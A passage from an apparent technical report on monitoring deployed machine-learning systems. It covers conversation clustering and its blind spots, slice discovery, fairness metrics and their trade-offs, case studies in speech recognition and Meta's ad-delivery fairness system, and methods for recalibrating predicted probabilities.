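The minimum cluster size that protects users also hides rare failures. A sample of 250,000 conversations contains about 25 cases of a failure that occurs once in 10,000. If every cluster needs at least 50 conversations, as in the Gemini study, these 25 cases can't form their own cluster. Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. For safety investigations, Anthropic therefore drops the minimum size and lets a small group of authorized staff trace results to accounts.

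In 2026 Anthropic renamed the system Anthropic Insights and let three outside research groups design studies with it. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that poorly worded questions put conversations into misleading categories, and that such errors are hard to catch when nobody can read the original conversations. Anthropic strongly suspected such an error in the results for an Oxford group, so it removed all the answers to one question.

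Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) lists further problems in its advice to researchers. If asked to criticize every conversation, Claude will find a fault even where nothing went wrong. Cluster titles tend to describe the worst members, so ordinary legal guidance may appear under "uncredentialed legal advice". About 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics, but each goes into only one cluster. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Anthropic therefore advises against using cluster sizes to measure how common a problem is. The published accuracy figures don't help with this, because they come from tests on conversation topics, not on judgments about Claude's behavior.

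### Automatic slice discovery

Clustering by topic can mix successes and failures. Slice discovery instead looks for groups of cases, called slices, that share a feature and on which the model does badly. *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of models that detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Many patients with collapsed lungs in the training images already had a chest drain, a common treatment, and the models learned to rely on it. They often missed collapsed lungs in patients without a drain. If nobody has labeled the X-rays for drains, the team can't simply compare error rates with and without them.

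Their algorithm, Domino, needs the cases, their true labels and the model's predictions. It works in three steps:

1. **Embed.** An embedding model trained on images with matching text gives similar numbers to images and phrases with similar meanings.
2. **Slice.** The algorithm assumes that each case belongs to one of several hidden slices. Each slice has a typical embedding and its own mix of true labels and predictions. The algorithm looks for the slices that best explain the data.
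3. **Describe.** It averages the embeddings in a slice and subtracts the average for the slice's most common class. It then picks the phrase whose embedding best matches the remainder. For the missed lungs, this removes "collapsed lung" and should leave something like "no chest drain".

In the second step, Domino maximizes this quantity:

Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ|Sⱼ) × P(yᵢ|Sⱼ)^γ × P(ŷᵢ|Sⱼ)^γ

P(Sⱼ) is the share of cases in slice j, and zᵢ, yᵢ and ŷᵢ are the embedding, true label and prediction for case i. Domino starts with provisional slices and calculates the probability that each case belongs to each slice. It then uses those probabilities to update the slices, and repeats both steps.

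The setting γ controls how much errors count relative to similarity. Suppose an image of a missed collapsed lung resembles the images in slice A a little more than those in slice B, by 0.6 to 0.4. The slices are equally large, and 90% of the patients in both have a collapsed lung. The model predicts "healthy" for 10% of slice A and 80% of slice B. With γ = 0, only similarity counts, and the case belongs to A with 60% probability. With γ = 1, similarity is multiplied by the slice's rates of collapsed lungs and "healthy" predictions. This gives 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.054 for A and 0.4 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.288 for B, so the case belongs to B with 84% probability, and B collects the missed cases.

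The researchers tested Domino in 1,235 settings with known weak slices, using photographs, chest X-rays and recordings of brain activity. It identified the slice in 36% of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. On photographs, its first-choice description named the slice correctly in 35% to 41% of settings, depending on the kind of slice. But when a model relied on a misleading clue, as with the chest drains, sorting photographs by true label and prediction worked better than Domino's second step.

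Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *CB-SLICE*, compared newer and older methods on four image datasets, each with two known weak slices. The ranges cover different datasets and versions of the model:

| Method | Top ten cases that belong to the known slice | All cases in the found slice that belong |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 0–25% | 1–11% |
| Domino | 41–86% | 2–58% |
| CB-SLICE | 78–100% | 66–95% |

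Domino's top ten cases can therefore look convincing even when most of the slice is unrelated. CB-SLICE does better, but it works only with models that first predict concepts a person can understand, such as "dark skin", and base their decisions on them. It also needs labels for those concepts. Neither column shows how many cases of the known slice a method missed. *GH-ESD* (2025) explains that earlier work mainly reports precision because a measure of missed cases depends on how researchers match found slices to known ones.

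### Checking that a slice is real

People still have to work out what the cases in a slice have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023) found that different people formed different hypotheses about the same slice. Even when a description fitted most of the images in a slice, the model didn't necessarily do badly on all images that matched it. The monitoring team therefore needs to test its hypothesis on new cases.

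A program that compares hundreds of groups will also find some whose error rates are high only by chance. In *Measurement Under Selection*, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026) propose shuffling the yes/no labels for a property such as "long question" among the cases, then measuring again how much the error rates of the "yes" and "no" cases differ. Repeating this many times shows how large a difference chance can produce. If the original difference is clearly larger, the property must also show a difference of at least ten percentage points, in the same direction, on cases that the team had set aside.

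The check confirmed a deliberately built weakness. Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 65% of questions that needed a long chain of lookups and 7.5% of the others. On samples from two public benchmarks, the check confirmed none of the properties tested. The errors in those samples may still have followed a pattern, because with 115 to 160 questions per test, a real difference of 15 percentage points would have passed the check less than 10% of the time. The difference had to be about 36 to 47 points to have an 80% chance of passing.

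### NVIDIA's 495 negative ratings

A team can work out which repair would help most by counting how many failures each cause produces. In *Adaptive Data Flywheel*, Shukla, Knowles and colleagues (2025) tried to do this for NVIDIA's internal assistant, which answers questions for more than 30,000 employees. A router sends each question to one of seven specialized components, and another step rewords it for the document search. In three months, users gave 729 positive and 495 negative ratings.

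| Cause | Negative ratings | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Routing | 26 | 5.25% |
| Rewording | About 16 | 3.2% |
| Other | 453 | 91.5% |

In one routing error, a question about vacation days in Canada went to the component for public holidays instead of the one for company policies. In a rewording error, the assistant expanded "RESS" to "Resource Planning" instead of "Real Estate & Site Services".

Shukla and colleagues do not break down the "other" group. They list five more possible sources of failure: finding documents, ranking them, inventing facts, citing sources and composing the answer. They give no counts for these, so the largest cause of dissatisfaction remains unknown. They call routing and rewording the two major failure modes, but those are the only two they counted. Some of the 453 users may also have disliked a correct answer.

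Even the smaller numbers are uncertain. The team read 250 of the negative cases and found ten rewording errors, which is 4%, not 3.2%. At that rate, there would be about 20 errors among all 495 cases, with a 95% Wilson interval of about 11 to 36 if the 250 were a random sample. An automated grader flagged 140 routing errors, of which people confirmed 32, so 77% of the flags were wrong. The paper incorrectly describes that 77% as the rate at which errors were detected.

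The repairs brought limited gains in accuracy. A smaller router trained on the collected data matched the old one's 96% accuracy and answered in 0.08 seconds instead of 0.26. Rewording accuracy rose from 73.8% to 77.5% on synthetic questions, which a model had generated from only four real failures. Fixing every routing and rewording error would have addressed less than a tenth of the negative ratings.

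### From a confirmed failure to a permanent test

A regression test repeats a case that once failed, to check that later changes haven't brought the fault back. For the question about Canadian vacation days, a team could proceed as follows:

1. Reproduce the failure and remove everything that isn't needed to trigger it, including personal details.
2. Have someone who knows the policy decide what should happen. Here, the question must reach the policy component.
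3. Add variants, such as other countries and other wordings, and keep some of them out of the training data.
4. Confirm that the old version fails the test and the repaired one passes.
5. Run the test before every release.

One run may not reveal the failure. If the old version fails on 5% of attempts, the team needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it fail at least once. The third step matters because a model can learn the training examples without learning the general rule. NVIDIA's rewording test gives weak evidence on this point because its training and test questions came from the same four failures.

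Each confirmed failure adds to the collection of tests, and running them all can become expensive. *CASPER* (2026) uses slices to decide which tests to run first after a change. For coding agents, *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) compares records of the agents' steps to pick a smaller set of tasks that represents their behavior. A representative set may omit unusual cases, so a team should run the tests for its most severe failures every time.

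### Why finds are not a failure rate

Of the ratings that NVIDIA's assistant received, 40% were negative, but negative ratings covered only around 2% of its roughly 2,000 weekly queries. The 40% figure probably overstates the failure rate because unhappy users are more likely to respond, and the 2% figure leaves out every failure that nobody rated. In the clinical trial table, 27% of the queued cells were wrong, compared with about 8% of all cells. The number of failures found also depends on search effort, so a team that doubles its effort may find more even while the system improves.

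Weighting cases according to their chance of selection can correct for the bias of a targeted search. *PinSieve* (2026), a system that passes low-risk content without human review, uses this weighting to estimate errors among the passed items. But *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) warns that if the search is very unlikely to select some failures, finding just one of them can dominate the estimate.

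Random sampling avoids these weights but gives only a rough estimate of how often rare failures occur. If reviewers read 30,000 random replies and find one failure, the 95% Wilson interval for the true rate runs from about one in 170,000 to one in 5,300.

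## How fairness checks are run over time

A fairness check compares how a system treats groups of people that a team has chosen in advance, such as men and women or speakers of different dialects. It differs from slice discovery, which searches for any group of cases on which the system does badly. The team has to repeat the fairness check because a new model, a new mix of users or an unrelated fix can create a gap between the groups.

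### One check from start to finish

Suppose a clinic uses a model that flags patients who probably have flu. Its staff could check it like this:

1. Choose the groups and the harm. Staff worry that the model overlooks flu in patients over 65, who then go home untreated.
2. Choose a measure. The harm falls on ill patients without a flag, so the staff measure the share of ill patients that the model misses.
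3. Collect labels. They give a laboratory test to a random sample of each age group, flagged or not, because testing only flagged patients would never reveal a missed case. Half of the younger patients have flu but only a fifth of the older ones. Finding 300 ill patients therefore takes about 600 tests in the younger group and 1,500 in the older one.
4. Estimate the gap. The model missed 60 of the 300 ill younger patients (20%) and 90 of the 300 ill older ones (30%). The gap is 10 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3 to 17.
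5. Investigate. Many of the missed older patients had flu without a fever, which was rare in the training data.
6. Fix the fault. The developer retrains the model on more patients of this kind.
7. Measure again. In a new sample, the model misses 20% of ill patients in both groups.

The gap would also have closed if the model had begun to miss 30% of the younger patients. Researchers call this leveling down, and it helps neither group. Staff therefore need to record each group's miss rate as well as the difference.

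### Four kinds of gap

The repaired model catches 80% of ill patients in each group (its recall), and 80% of the patients it flags have flu (its precision). For 1,000 patients in each group, the results look like this:

| | Younger | Older |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with flu | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, with flu | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, without flu | 100 | 40 |
| Selection rate (flagged, of all patients) | 50% | 20% |
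| False-negative rate (missed, of those with flu) | 20% | 20% |
| False-positive rate (flagged, of those without flu) | 20% | 5% |
| Precision (with flu, of those flagged) | 80% | 80% |

Measuring a selection-rate gap requires no ground truth, so it is useful when a system hands out an opportunity, such as a job interview, and nobody knows who would have benefited. In the clinic, the 30-point gap is harmless because more of the younger patients are ill.

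*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that the right choice among the other measures depends on the use. A false-negative gap matters for a screening test that leads to a second look, because people the test misses don't get one. A false-positive gap matters for detention, where an error means locking up someone who would not have offended. A calibration gap means that the same score indicates different risks in different groups, which misleads a doctor who applies one threshold to everyone. Precision plays a similar role for yes-or-no flags.

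### Why the measures conflict

The flu model has equal recall and precision in both groups, yet it wrongly flags 20% of healthy younger patients and only 5% of healthy older ones. These rates follow from the base rate p, the share of a group that has the condition:

false-positive rate = p/(1 − p) × (1 − precision)/precision × recall

If a share p of a group is ill, correct flags make up p × recall of the group, and there are on average (1 − precision)/precision wrong flags for each correct one. Multiplying the two gives wrong flags as a share of the group, and dividing that by the healthy share, 1 − p, gives the false positive rate. The rate is 0.5/0.5 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 20% for younger patients and 0.2/0.8 × 0.2/0.8 × 0.8 = 5% for older ones.

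Alexandra Chouldechova published this relation in 2017. It implies that if two groups have different base rates, an imperfect classifier can't have the same precision, false-positive rate and false-negative rate for both.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a similar theorem for models that give probabilities. They required calibration in each group, the same average score a for ill people in both groups, and the same average score b for healthy people. Calibration makes a group's average score equal to its base rate p, so pa + (1 − p)b = p. With base rates of 50% and 20%, the only solution is a = 1 and b = 0, so the model must give every ill person a score of 1 and every healthy person a score of 0.

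Both results were relevant to a dispute about COMPAS, a score that US courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend had been more likely than white ones to get a high-risk score. The developer, Northpointe, replied that a high score was about equally reliable for both groups. Both statements could be true because the recorded rates of reoffending differed between the groups. *Fairness in Criminal Justice Risk Assessments* (2017) concludes that anyone who insists on equal precision must accept unequal error rates, and vice versa.

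People disagree about which measure should take priority. *Fairness in machine learning* (2020) argues against equal false-positive rates as a measure of fairness. One reason to agree is that equalizing them usually requires a separate threshold for each group, so a younger patient with a 60% chance of flu might not be flagged while an older patient with the same chance is. But recorded base rates can also be unfair. If police arrest one group more often for the same conduct, a score calibrated to arrests will overstate that group's risk. *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (2022) defines unfairness as discrimination that is wrong unless something justifies it. Under that definition, a statistical gap alone can't show whether a system is unfair.

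One compromise is to keep calibration and equalize only one error rate. *On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) shows that this is possible, but that no method does better than randomizing some of an existing model's predictions. In practice, this means leveling down, or making predictions worse for the group with the lower error rate until the rates match.

A team is therefore better off choosing its main measure before it sees the results, based on the harm it wants to prevent. It should also record base rates. As in the earlier example of label shift, precision rises when flu becomes more common, so an outbreak only among older patients can create a precision gap between age groups even though the model works as before.

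### Small groups, overlapping groups and repeated tests

Suppose the clinic also checks a small ethnic group and finds only 20 ill patients, six of whom the model missed. The miss rate is again 30%, but its 95% Wilson interval runs from 15% to 52%. With so few patients, staff could easily overlook a serious gap. They can test more people from the group or combine several months of results, though combining results means they will notice changes later.

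Groups also overlap. A model might miss 10% of young men, 30% of young women, 30% of older men and 10% of older women. If the four groups are equally large, it misses 20% of men, women, younger people and older people, so neither a check by sex nor a check by age shows a difference. Checking combinations quickly increases the number of groups, since two sexes, five age bands and seven ethnicities make 70.

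With so many comparisons, some groups look bad by chance, so the team needs the same corrections as for any large set of alarms. Chance can also make a repair look successful, because teams tend to repair the model for whichever group did worst and then measure that group again. If 20 groups each have 100 ill patients and a true miss rate of 20%, the worst group will typically show a rate of about 28%. The next month, its rate will probably be back near 20%, even if nobody changed the model. The team can avoid mistaking this for progress by running the old and new models on the same fresh sample.

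### When nobody recorded the group

Many companies don't know their users' race, so they estimate it. One method, Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), combines a person's surname with their neighborhood. Suppose 40% of people with a certain surname belong to group A and 60% to group B, and a neighborhood contains 2% of all members of A but only 0.5% of all members of B. The method multiplies the two figures for each group (0.4 × 2 = 0.8 for A and 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for B), then divides A's result by the total, so a resident with that surname has a 0.8/1.1 = 73% chance of belonging to A. A fairness check with a 50% threshold would count this person as a member of A, while one with an 80% threshold would count them in neither group.

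Wrong guesses about group membership usually make a gap look smaller. If the true miss rates are 30% in A and 20% in B, but a fifth of the people labeled A belong to B and a tenth of those labeled B belong to A, the check will show about 28% and 21%, shrinking the gap from 10 points to 7. This assumes that the wrong guesses are unrelated to the model's errors. A method that recognizes only members of A who live in the most segregated areas could overstate the gap if the model does worst there.

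Leaving out people without a label creates another bias. For *Into the Unknown* (2026), Corpus and Koenecke worked with a US state agency that advertised help for small businesses on Google. Google labels users as male, female or unknown, and the ads went disproportionately to users labeled male. An advertiser can correct this by targeting men and women separately, but the ads then reach no one labeled unknown. These users are more likely to be non-binary or to have left few traces online, which is associated with lower income. Corpus and Koenecke included unknown users when they split the budget between groups, which reduced the skew at a lower cost than finer targeting would have.

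### Multicalibration

A model can be well calibrated for women and for people over 65 but badly calibrated for women over 65. Multicalibration means calibration within every group on a long list, including overlapping ones. A basic procedure works like this:

1. List the groups and collect recent cases with known outcomes, say 10,000.
2. Sort the cases into bins by predicted probability.
3. For every group in every bin, compare the average prediction with what happened. Suppose the model gave 400 women over 65 a 20% chance of flu, and 120 of them (30%) had it.
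4. Correct a difference that is too large to put down to chance. Here, the program adds 10 points to the predictions for women over 65 in that bin.
5. Sort and compare again, because the correction changes the averages of every overlapping group. Stop when all remaining differences are below a chosen tolerance.
6. Test the result on new cases, since a long search can end up fitting chance patterns.

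The search has to end because each correction lowers the average squared error of the predictions, which can't fall below zero. Correcting 4% of the cases by 10 percentage points, for example, lowers it by 0.04 × 0.1² = 0.0004. Multicalibration therefore doesn't need to make predictions less accurate for one group to make them more accurate for another. But a corrected prediction can still push some people over a threshold, and error rates still differ between groups with different base rates.

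Meta uses multicalibration in live systems. *MCGrad* (2025) describes a version built on gradient boosting, which adds many small corrective models one after another. In live A/B tests, it significantly outperformed Platt scaling, a standard method that applies one adjustment to all predictions, on 24 of 27 models, and Meta adopted it for those 24. These overall gains don't show which groups of people benefited.

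### Speech recognition since 2020

In 2020, Allison Koenecke and colleagues tested speech recognizers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on interviews with 73 Black and 42 white Americans. The average word error rate was 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Scott, Liang and colleagues took this result as their starting point in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025). In 2022, they measured average error rates of 20% for Black speakers and 15% for white speakers across four commercial systems. This doesn't show that the gap narrowed, because they used word lists instead of interviews and had only four speakers per group.

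*Toward Fairness in Speech Recognition* (Dheram, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2022) describes how Amazon checked its assistant's speech recognizer. The team didn't know individual users' backgrounds, so it looked for ZIP codes where at least 75% of residents shared a census characteristic, then picked the characteristic with the largest gap in the recognizer's confidence. The 431 ZIP codes in this group supplied less than 1% of the training data. As an alternative, the team sorted voices into 50 clusters by sound and took the 10% of clusters with the lowest confidence. An older recognizer's error rate was 65% higher for this second group than for other speakers, and 42% higher for the ZIP-code group, although the test recordings differed.

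Labels were also less reliable for the disadvantaged speakers. Three people transcribed each recording independently, and all three disagreed on 26% of recordings from the ZIP-code group, compared with 17% of the others. Some of the recognizer's apparent errors may therefore have been the transcribers'.

Giving a newer recognizer each speaker's group cut the relative gap from 56.3% to 38.5%. Errors fell by 10% in the disadvantaged group and rose by 1.6% among everyone else. Without that increase, the gap would still have fallen to about 41%, so most of the narrowing came from fewer errors in the disadvantaged group. Dheram and colleagues don't consider the increase for other users significant. But those users supply more than 99% of the speech, so if the increase is real, it adds roughly 13 errors for every one the change removes.

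Garg, Huo and colleagues at Google tried a different repair in *Improving Speech Recognition for African American English With Audio Classification* (2023). They trained a program to detect African American English, a dialect that over 30 million Americans speak daily. They used it with rough location data to pick about 8 million voice searches, had a stronger model transcribe them, and trained the speech recognizer further on the transcribed searches.

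| Test | African American English, before → after | Comparison speech, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Searches from southern areas, compared with areas where mainstream English is common | 6.5% → 6.0% | 5.2% → 5.2% |
| Searches from the 70 largest metropolitan areas | 6.6% → 6.4% | 4.3% → 4.4% |
| Identical short phrases | 2.1% → 1.8% | 1.2% → 1.3% |

In the first test, the gap narrowed entirely because results improved for speakers of African American English. In the other two, a small part of the narrowing came from slightly worse results for other speakers. The same program chose the training and test recordings, so speakers whose dialect it doesn't recognize are missing from both. Google and Amazon ran these tests on recorded speech, so the results show that the repairs can work but not how much users gained.

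Newer speech recognizers still have racial gaps in accuracy. In *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?*, Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues (2026) tested nine downloadable models on about 26,000 recordings of Americans reading from the same set of sentences. Black speakers had the highest error rate in every model, and in eight of the nine the confidence intervals for Black and white speakers didn't overlap. The researchers didn't test deployed voice assistants, and reading aloud differs from asking a smart speaker for a song.

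The most accurate model, Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, had an error rate of 8.5% for Black speakers and 2.8% for white speakers. The oldest type of model, Wav2Vec2, had the smallest relative gap: its worst group's error rate was 1.58 times its best group's. But its error rate for Black speakers was 41.6%, so they would be much better off with Qwen3-ASR-1.7B, despite its larger relative gap. Ginjala and colleagues call a small gap with high error rates "low-accuracy parity" and recommend reporting each group's error rate together with the relative gap.

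An update can narrow one gap between groups and widen another. From the small to the large version of OpenAI's Whisper, the ratio of the worst to the best error rate among ethnic groups fell from 4.04 to 3.13, but the same ratio among accents rose from 3.23 to 5.34. A team that repeated only the ethnicity check would have missed the wider accent gap. That gap grew because the large version often inserted words that nobody had said when transcribing Indian-accented English. Its error rate for that accent was 19.0%, compared with 17.6% for the small version and 13.2% for the medium one.

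None of these later tests ran the 2020 interviews through the same companies' current products, so they can't show how far the original gap has closed, even though error rates for Black speakers are now far below 35% on some easier recordings.

### Who sees housing ads

Like a recommendation engine, an ad system predicts which users will respond to which ads. In June 2022 the US government alleged that Meta's algorithms discriminated in choosing who saw housing ads, according to the Justice Department's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc., f/k/a Facebook, Inc. (S.D.N.Y.)*. Under the settlement, Meta built the Variance Reduction System (VRS), which launched in early 2023, according to Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023).

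VRS compares a group's share of an ad's views with its share of all ad views among the people whom the advertiser allowed the ad to reach. The settlement defines variance, unlike its usual statistical meaning, as half the sum of the absolute differences. If men and women each account for half of the eligible views, but men account for 40% of the ad's views and women for 60%, the variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 10%. A tenth of the ad's views would have to move from women to men to remove the difference. VRS measures the variance while an ad is running and raises or lowers the bids for showing it to particular users. Because VRS checks selection rates, it doesn't require knowing who would have rented an advertised apartment.

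The settlement set the share of ads that must stay within a variance of 10% and of 5%. Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024), by the consulting firm that acts as independent reviewer, gives these results for ads with more than 1,000 views between May and August 2024:

| Characteristic | Maximum variance | Required share of ads | Actual share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex | 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
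| Sex | 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race or ethnicity | 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, but the table has no figures from before VRS, so it doesn't show whether VRS improved the results. Guidehouse calculated its results from totals that Meta supplied. Meta estimates race with BISG and a 50% threshold, and Guidehouse found, using artificial data, that changing the threshold changes the results.

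In *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025), Imana, Shen and colleagues measured the effect of VRS from outside Meta. They ran 36 pairs of identical ads for a day each and switched VRS on for one ad in each pair by labeling it as a housing ad. The ads were actually for products such as hair care or golf, because leaving a real housing ad unlabeled breaks Meta's rules. They chose the audiences from North Carolina voter records, which list race and gender.

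Without VRS, the variance by race exceeded 10% in all 18 tests. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. Variance by gender was already below 5% in 15 of 18 tests, so VRS had less room to reduce it. Imana and colleagues had to estimate the eligible shares by averaging the ads that ran with VRS, which may make VRS look somewhat better than it is. But the views themselves also changed a lot, with Black users receiving 60% to 65% of the hair ad's views without VRS and 43% to 44% with it.

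The gap narrowed partly through leveling down. On average, ads with VRS reached 9.8% fewer people and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of the six tests with the hair ad, both compared groups lost reach. The settlement allows this because its metric counts views instead of people. For example, an ad that 100 men each see once and one woman sees 100 times would have no variance by gender.

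The loss was avoidable. When Imana and colleagues split the same budget equally among Black men, Black women, white men and white women, the ads generally reached more people in every group than they did with VRS, and cost less per person reached. Advertisers often lack the data on race needed to do this, but Meta could use its own estimates.

Meta voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit ads, where it worked less well. When the researchers labeled the hair ad as a job or credit ad, Black users still received 55% to 60% of its views, and the variance stayed above the 10% limit for housing ads.

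Court oversight of the settlement was due to run until June 27, 2026, according to the Justice Department. The department's case page lists five Guidehouse reports, the last from October 2024 with an update that December. ConductAtlas's (2026) comparison of versions of Meta's help page indicates that it still treated housing ads as a special category in September 2026, but this doesn't establish that VRS is still running. The legal pressure behind such checks may also weaken. *The Geography of Algorithmic Judgment* (2026) reports that the US housing department has proposed rescinding its disparate impact rule, under which a practice can be unlawful because of its unequal effects even if nobody intended them.

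## How predicted probabilities are recalibrated

EuroSCORE estimates the risk that a patient will die in hospital after heart surgery. In a study of 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, its average estimate rose from 5.6% in 2001 to 7.6% in 2011, while the share of patients who died fell from 4.1% to 2.8%. Yet EuroSCORE ranked patients about as well as before. Its AUC, here the chance that it gives a patient who dies a higher risk than one who survives, stayed between 0.79 and 0.85. Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues (2023) use this case in *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* to argue that passing a test once doesn't settle whether a model works.

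Recalibration suits this kind of fault because it keeps the model and adjusts only the probabilities. The adjustment matters wherever people or software act on the number itself, as when a surgeon decides whether to operate or an ad system bases a bid on the chance of a click.

### Measuring the error

To draw a reliability diagram, people sort cases into bins by predicted probability and plot how often the event happened in each bin against the average prediction. A calibrated model's points lie near the diagonal. Points below it mean the predictions were too high.

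In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it gave itself at least a 50% chance of settling, state a probability for each, and then try to settle them. The model settled nine of the 87 conjectures that remained after the researchers removed unclear and already solved problems.

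| Predicted chance | Conjectures | Average prediction | Share settled | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–59% | 42 | 52.5% | 4.8% | 47.7 |
| 60–69% | 19 | 62.1% | 5.3% | 56.8 |
| 70–79% | 17 | 72.4% | 17.6% | 54.8 |
| 80–89% | 8 | 82.5% | 37.5% | 45.0 |
| 90–99% | 1 | 90.0% | 0% | 90.0 |

The expected calibration error (ECE) averages the gaps, weighted by the number of cases in each bin:

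ECE = Σ (cases in bin / all cases) × |average prediction − observed share|

The weighted average here is (42 × 47.7 + 19 × 56.8 + 17 × 54.8 + 8 × 45.0 + 1 × 90.0)/87, or 51.3 percentage points.

The measured gap between predicted and observed rates depends on how predictions are grouped into bins. Suppose a bin covers predictions from 20% to 40%. Half of its patients are given a 22% chance of flu and half 38%, but 32% of the first half and 28% of the second have it. The average prediction and the observed share are both 30%, so the gap is zero, although every prediction is ten points off. Narrower bins would expose the error, but they contain fewer cases, so chance creates larger gaps. For patients with a true risk of 20%, the observed share differs from that risk by almost ten points on average in a bin of ten and about three in a bin of 100. ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026),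 who tested 15 language models in *ConfidenceBench*, therefore also report a smoothed version of the measure without sharp boundaries between bins.

Two other scores need no bins. With p as the predicted probability and y as 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise, they are averages over all cases of:

Brier score: (p − y)²

Log loss: −ln p if the event happened, −ln(1 − p) if it didn't

If an event predicted at 60% fails to happen, the Brier score for that case is 0.36 and the log loss is 0.92. For a prediction of 99%, they are 0.98 and 4.6, so log loss penalizes confident errors much more heavily. Both are proper scoring rules, so a forecaster gets the best expected score by stating its true estimate.

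The conjecture forecasts had a Brier score of 0.351. Forecasting 50% every time would have scored 0.25, and forecasting 10.3%, the share actually settled, would have scored 0.093. The 10.3% forecast would also have had an ECE of zero, although it gives every conjecture the same probability. The Brier score and log loss depend both on calibration and on how well a model separates likely from unlikely events, so a team needs to check calibration and ranking separately to see which one improved.

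### Four ways to correct it

**Intercept shift.** The simplest correction multiplies every prediction's odds by the same factor. The odds of a probability p are p/(1 − p), and their logarithm is the logit. If q is the corrected probability:

logit(q) = logit(p) + b

Suppose events that the model scores at 20% now happen 10% of the time. The odds have fallen from 1/4 to 1/9, so the factor is 4/9 and b is ln(4/9), or about −0.81. A 50% prediction has odds of 1, which become 4/9. The corrected probability is (4/9)/(1 + 4/9) = 4/13, or about 31%. Multiplying the odds keeps the results between 0 and 100%, whereas doubling a 60% probability would give 120%.

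Multiplying every patient's odds by the same factor corrects exactly for label shift. By Bayes' rule, a patient's odds of flu are the odds in the population multiplied by the strength of the patient's symptoms as evidence, and label shift changes only the population odds. In the earlier example, flu rose from 10% to 40% of patients, so the population odds rose from 1/9 to 2/3, a factor of six. Converting the old prediction of 44% to odds, multiplying by six and converting back gives the correct new probability of 82%.

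When predictions differ, the usual method picks the b that makes the average corrected prediction equal to the observed share. For the conjectures, this means dividing the odds by about 16. Based on the average prediction in each band, the corrected probabilities give expected counts of 2.7, 1.8, 2.4, 1.8 and 0.4 settled conjectures; the actual counts were 2, 1, 3, 3 and 0. The ECE falls from 51 points to about four. The error would probably be larger on new conjectures, because the factor was fitted to these same nine successes.

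**Platt scaling.** An intercept shift can't fix predictions that are too extreme in both directions. Platt scaling adds a slope, a:

logit(q) = a × logit(p) + b

With a slope of a = 0.5 and an intercept of b = 0, a 95% prediction becomes 81%, a 5% prediction becomes 19%, and 50% stays the same. Overconfident models need a slope below 1, and underconfident models need one above 1. Medical researchers fit the same equation to check a model, and call the fitted values the calibration intercept and slope. When they estimate the intercept alone, they fix the slope at 1, so the ideal intercept is 0.

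Platt scaling estimates only two numbers, a and b, so it works with fairly little data. Gupta and Ramdas (2023) point out in *Online Platt Scaling with Calibeating* that it can't correct every pattern of error. If a model's predictions are accurate for low and high risks but much too high in the middle, no choice of a and b will fix them completely.

**Temperature scaling.** A model that chooses among several classes computes a score for each and converts the scores z to probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides all the scores by one number, T:

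probability of class k = exp(zₖ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose three diagnoses have scores of 3, 1 and 0. With a temperature T of 1, their probabilities are 84%, 11% and 4%. With T = 2, they are 63%, 23% and 14%. The first diagnosis remains the most probable, so accuracy doesn't change. With two classes, temperature scaling is Platt scaling with a = 1/T and b = 0. Because b is fixed at 0, it can't correct for an outcome that has become rarer.

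In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) used this method to reduce one network's ECE on photographs in 100 categories from 16.5% to 1.3%. A version of the method with more than 10,000 adjustable numbers raised the ECE to 25.5% because it overfitted the 5,000 photographs used to tune it.

**Isotonic regression** assumes only that a higher score never means a lower risk. It finds the non-decreasing step function q = f(p) that minimizes Σ(f(pᵢ) − yᵢ)². Suppose four equally large groups have scores of 10%, 20%, 30% and 40%, and the event happens in 5%, 25%, 15% and 50% of them. The middle two rates are in the wrong order, so the method merges those groups and gives both the average, 20%.

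Isotonic regression can fit curves that Platt scaling can't, but it estimates the risk at each step of its curve from only the cases on that step. With 100 cases and a risk of 20%, a step's margin of error is about eight percentage points either way. Ten steps this imprecise already require 1,000 labeled cases. If few cases are high-risk, the highest steps are poorly estimated even when the total is large. In Guo and colleagues' image tests, temperature scaling had a lower expected calibration error than isotonic regression in 14 of 15 comparisons.

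### Why the ranking stays the same

An intercept shift and Platt scaling with a positive slope both keep all cases in the same order. Isotonic regression can create ties but never reverses two cases. If a clinic has time to treat only the 50 patients with the highest predicted risk, recalibration will hardly change whom it treats. But if it treats everyone above 40%, a patient whose predicted risk falls from 50% to 31% will no longer qualify.

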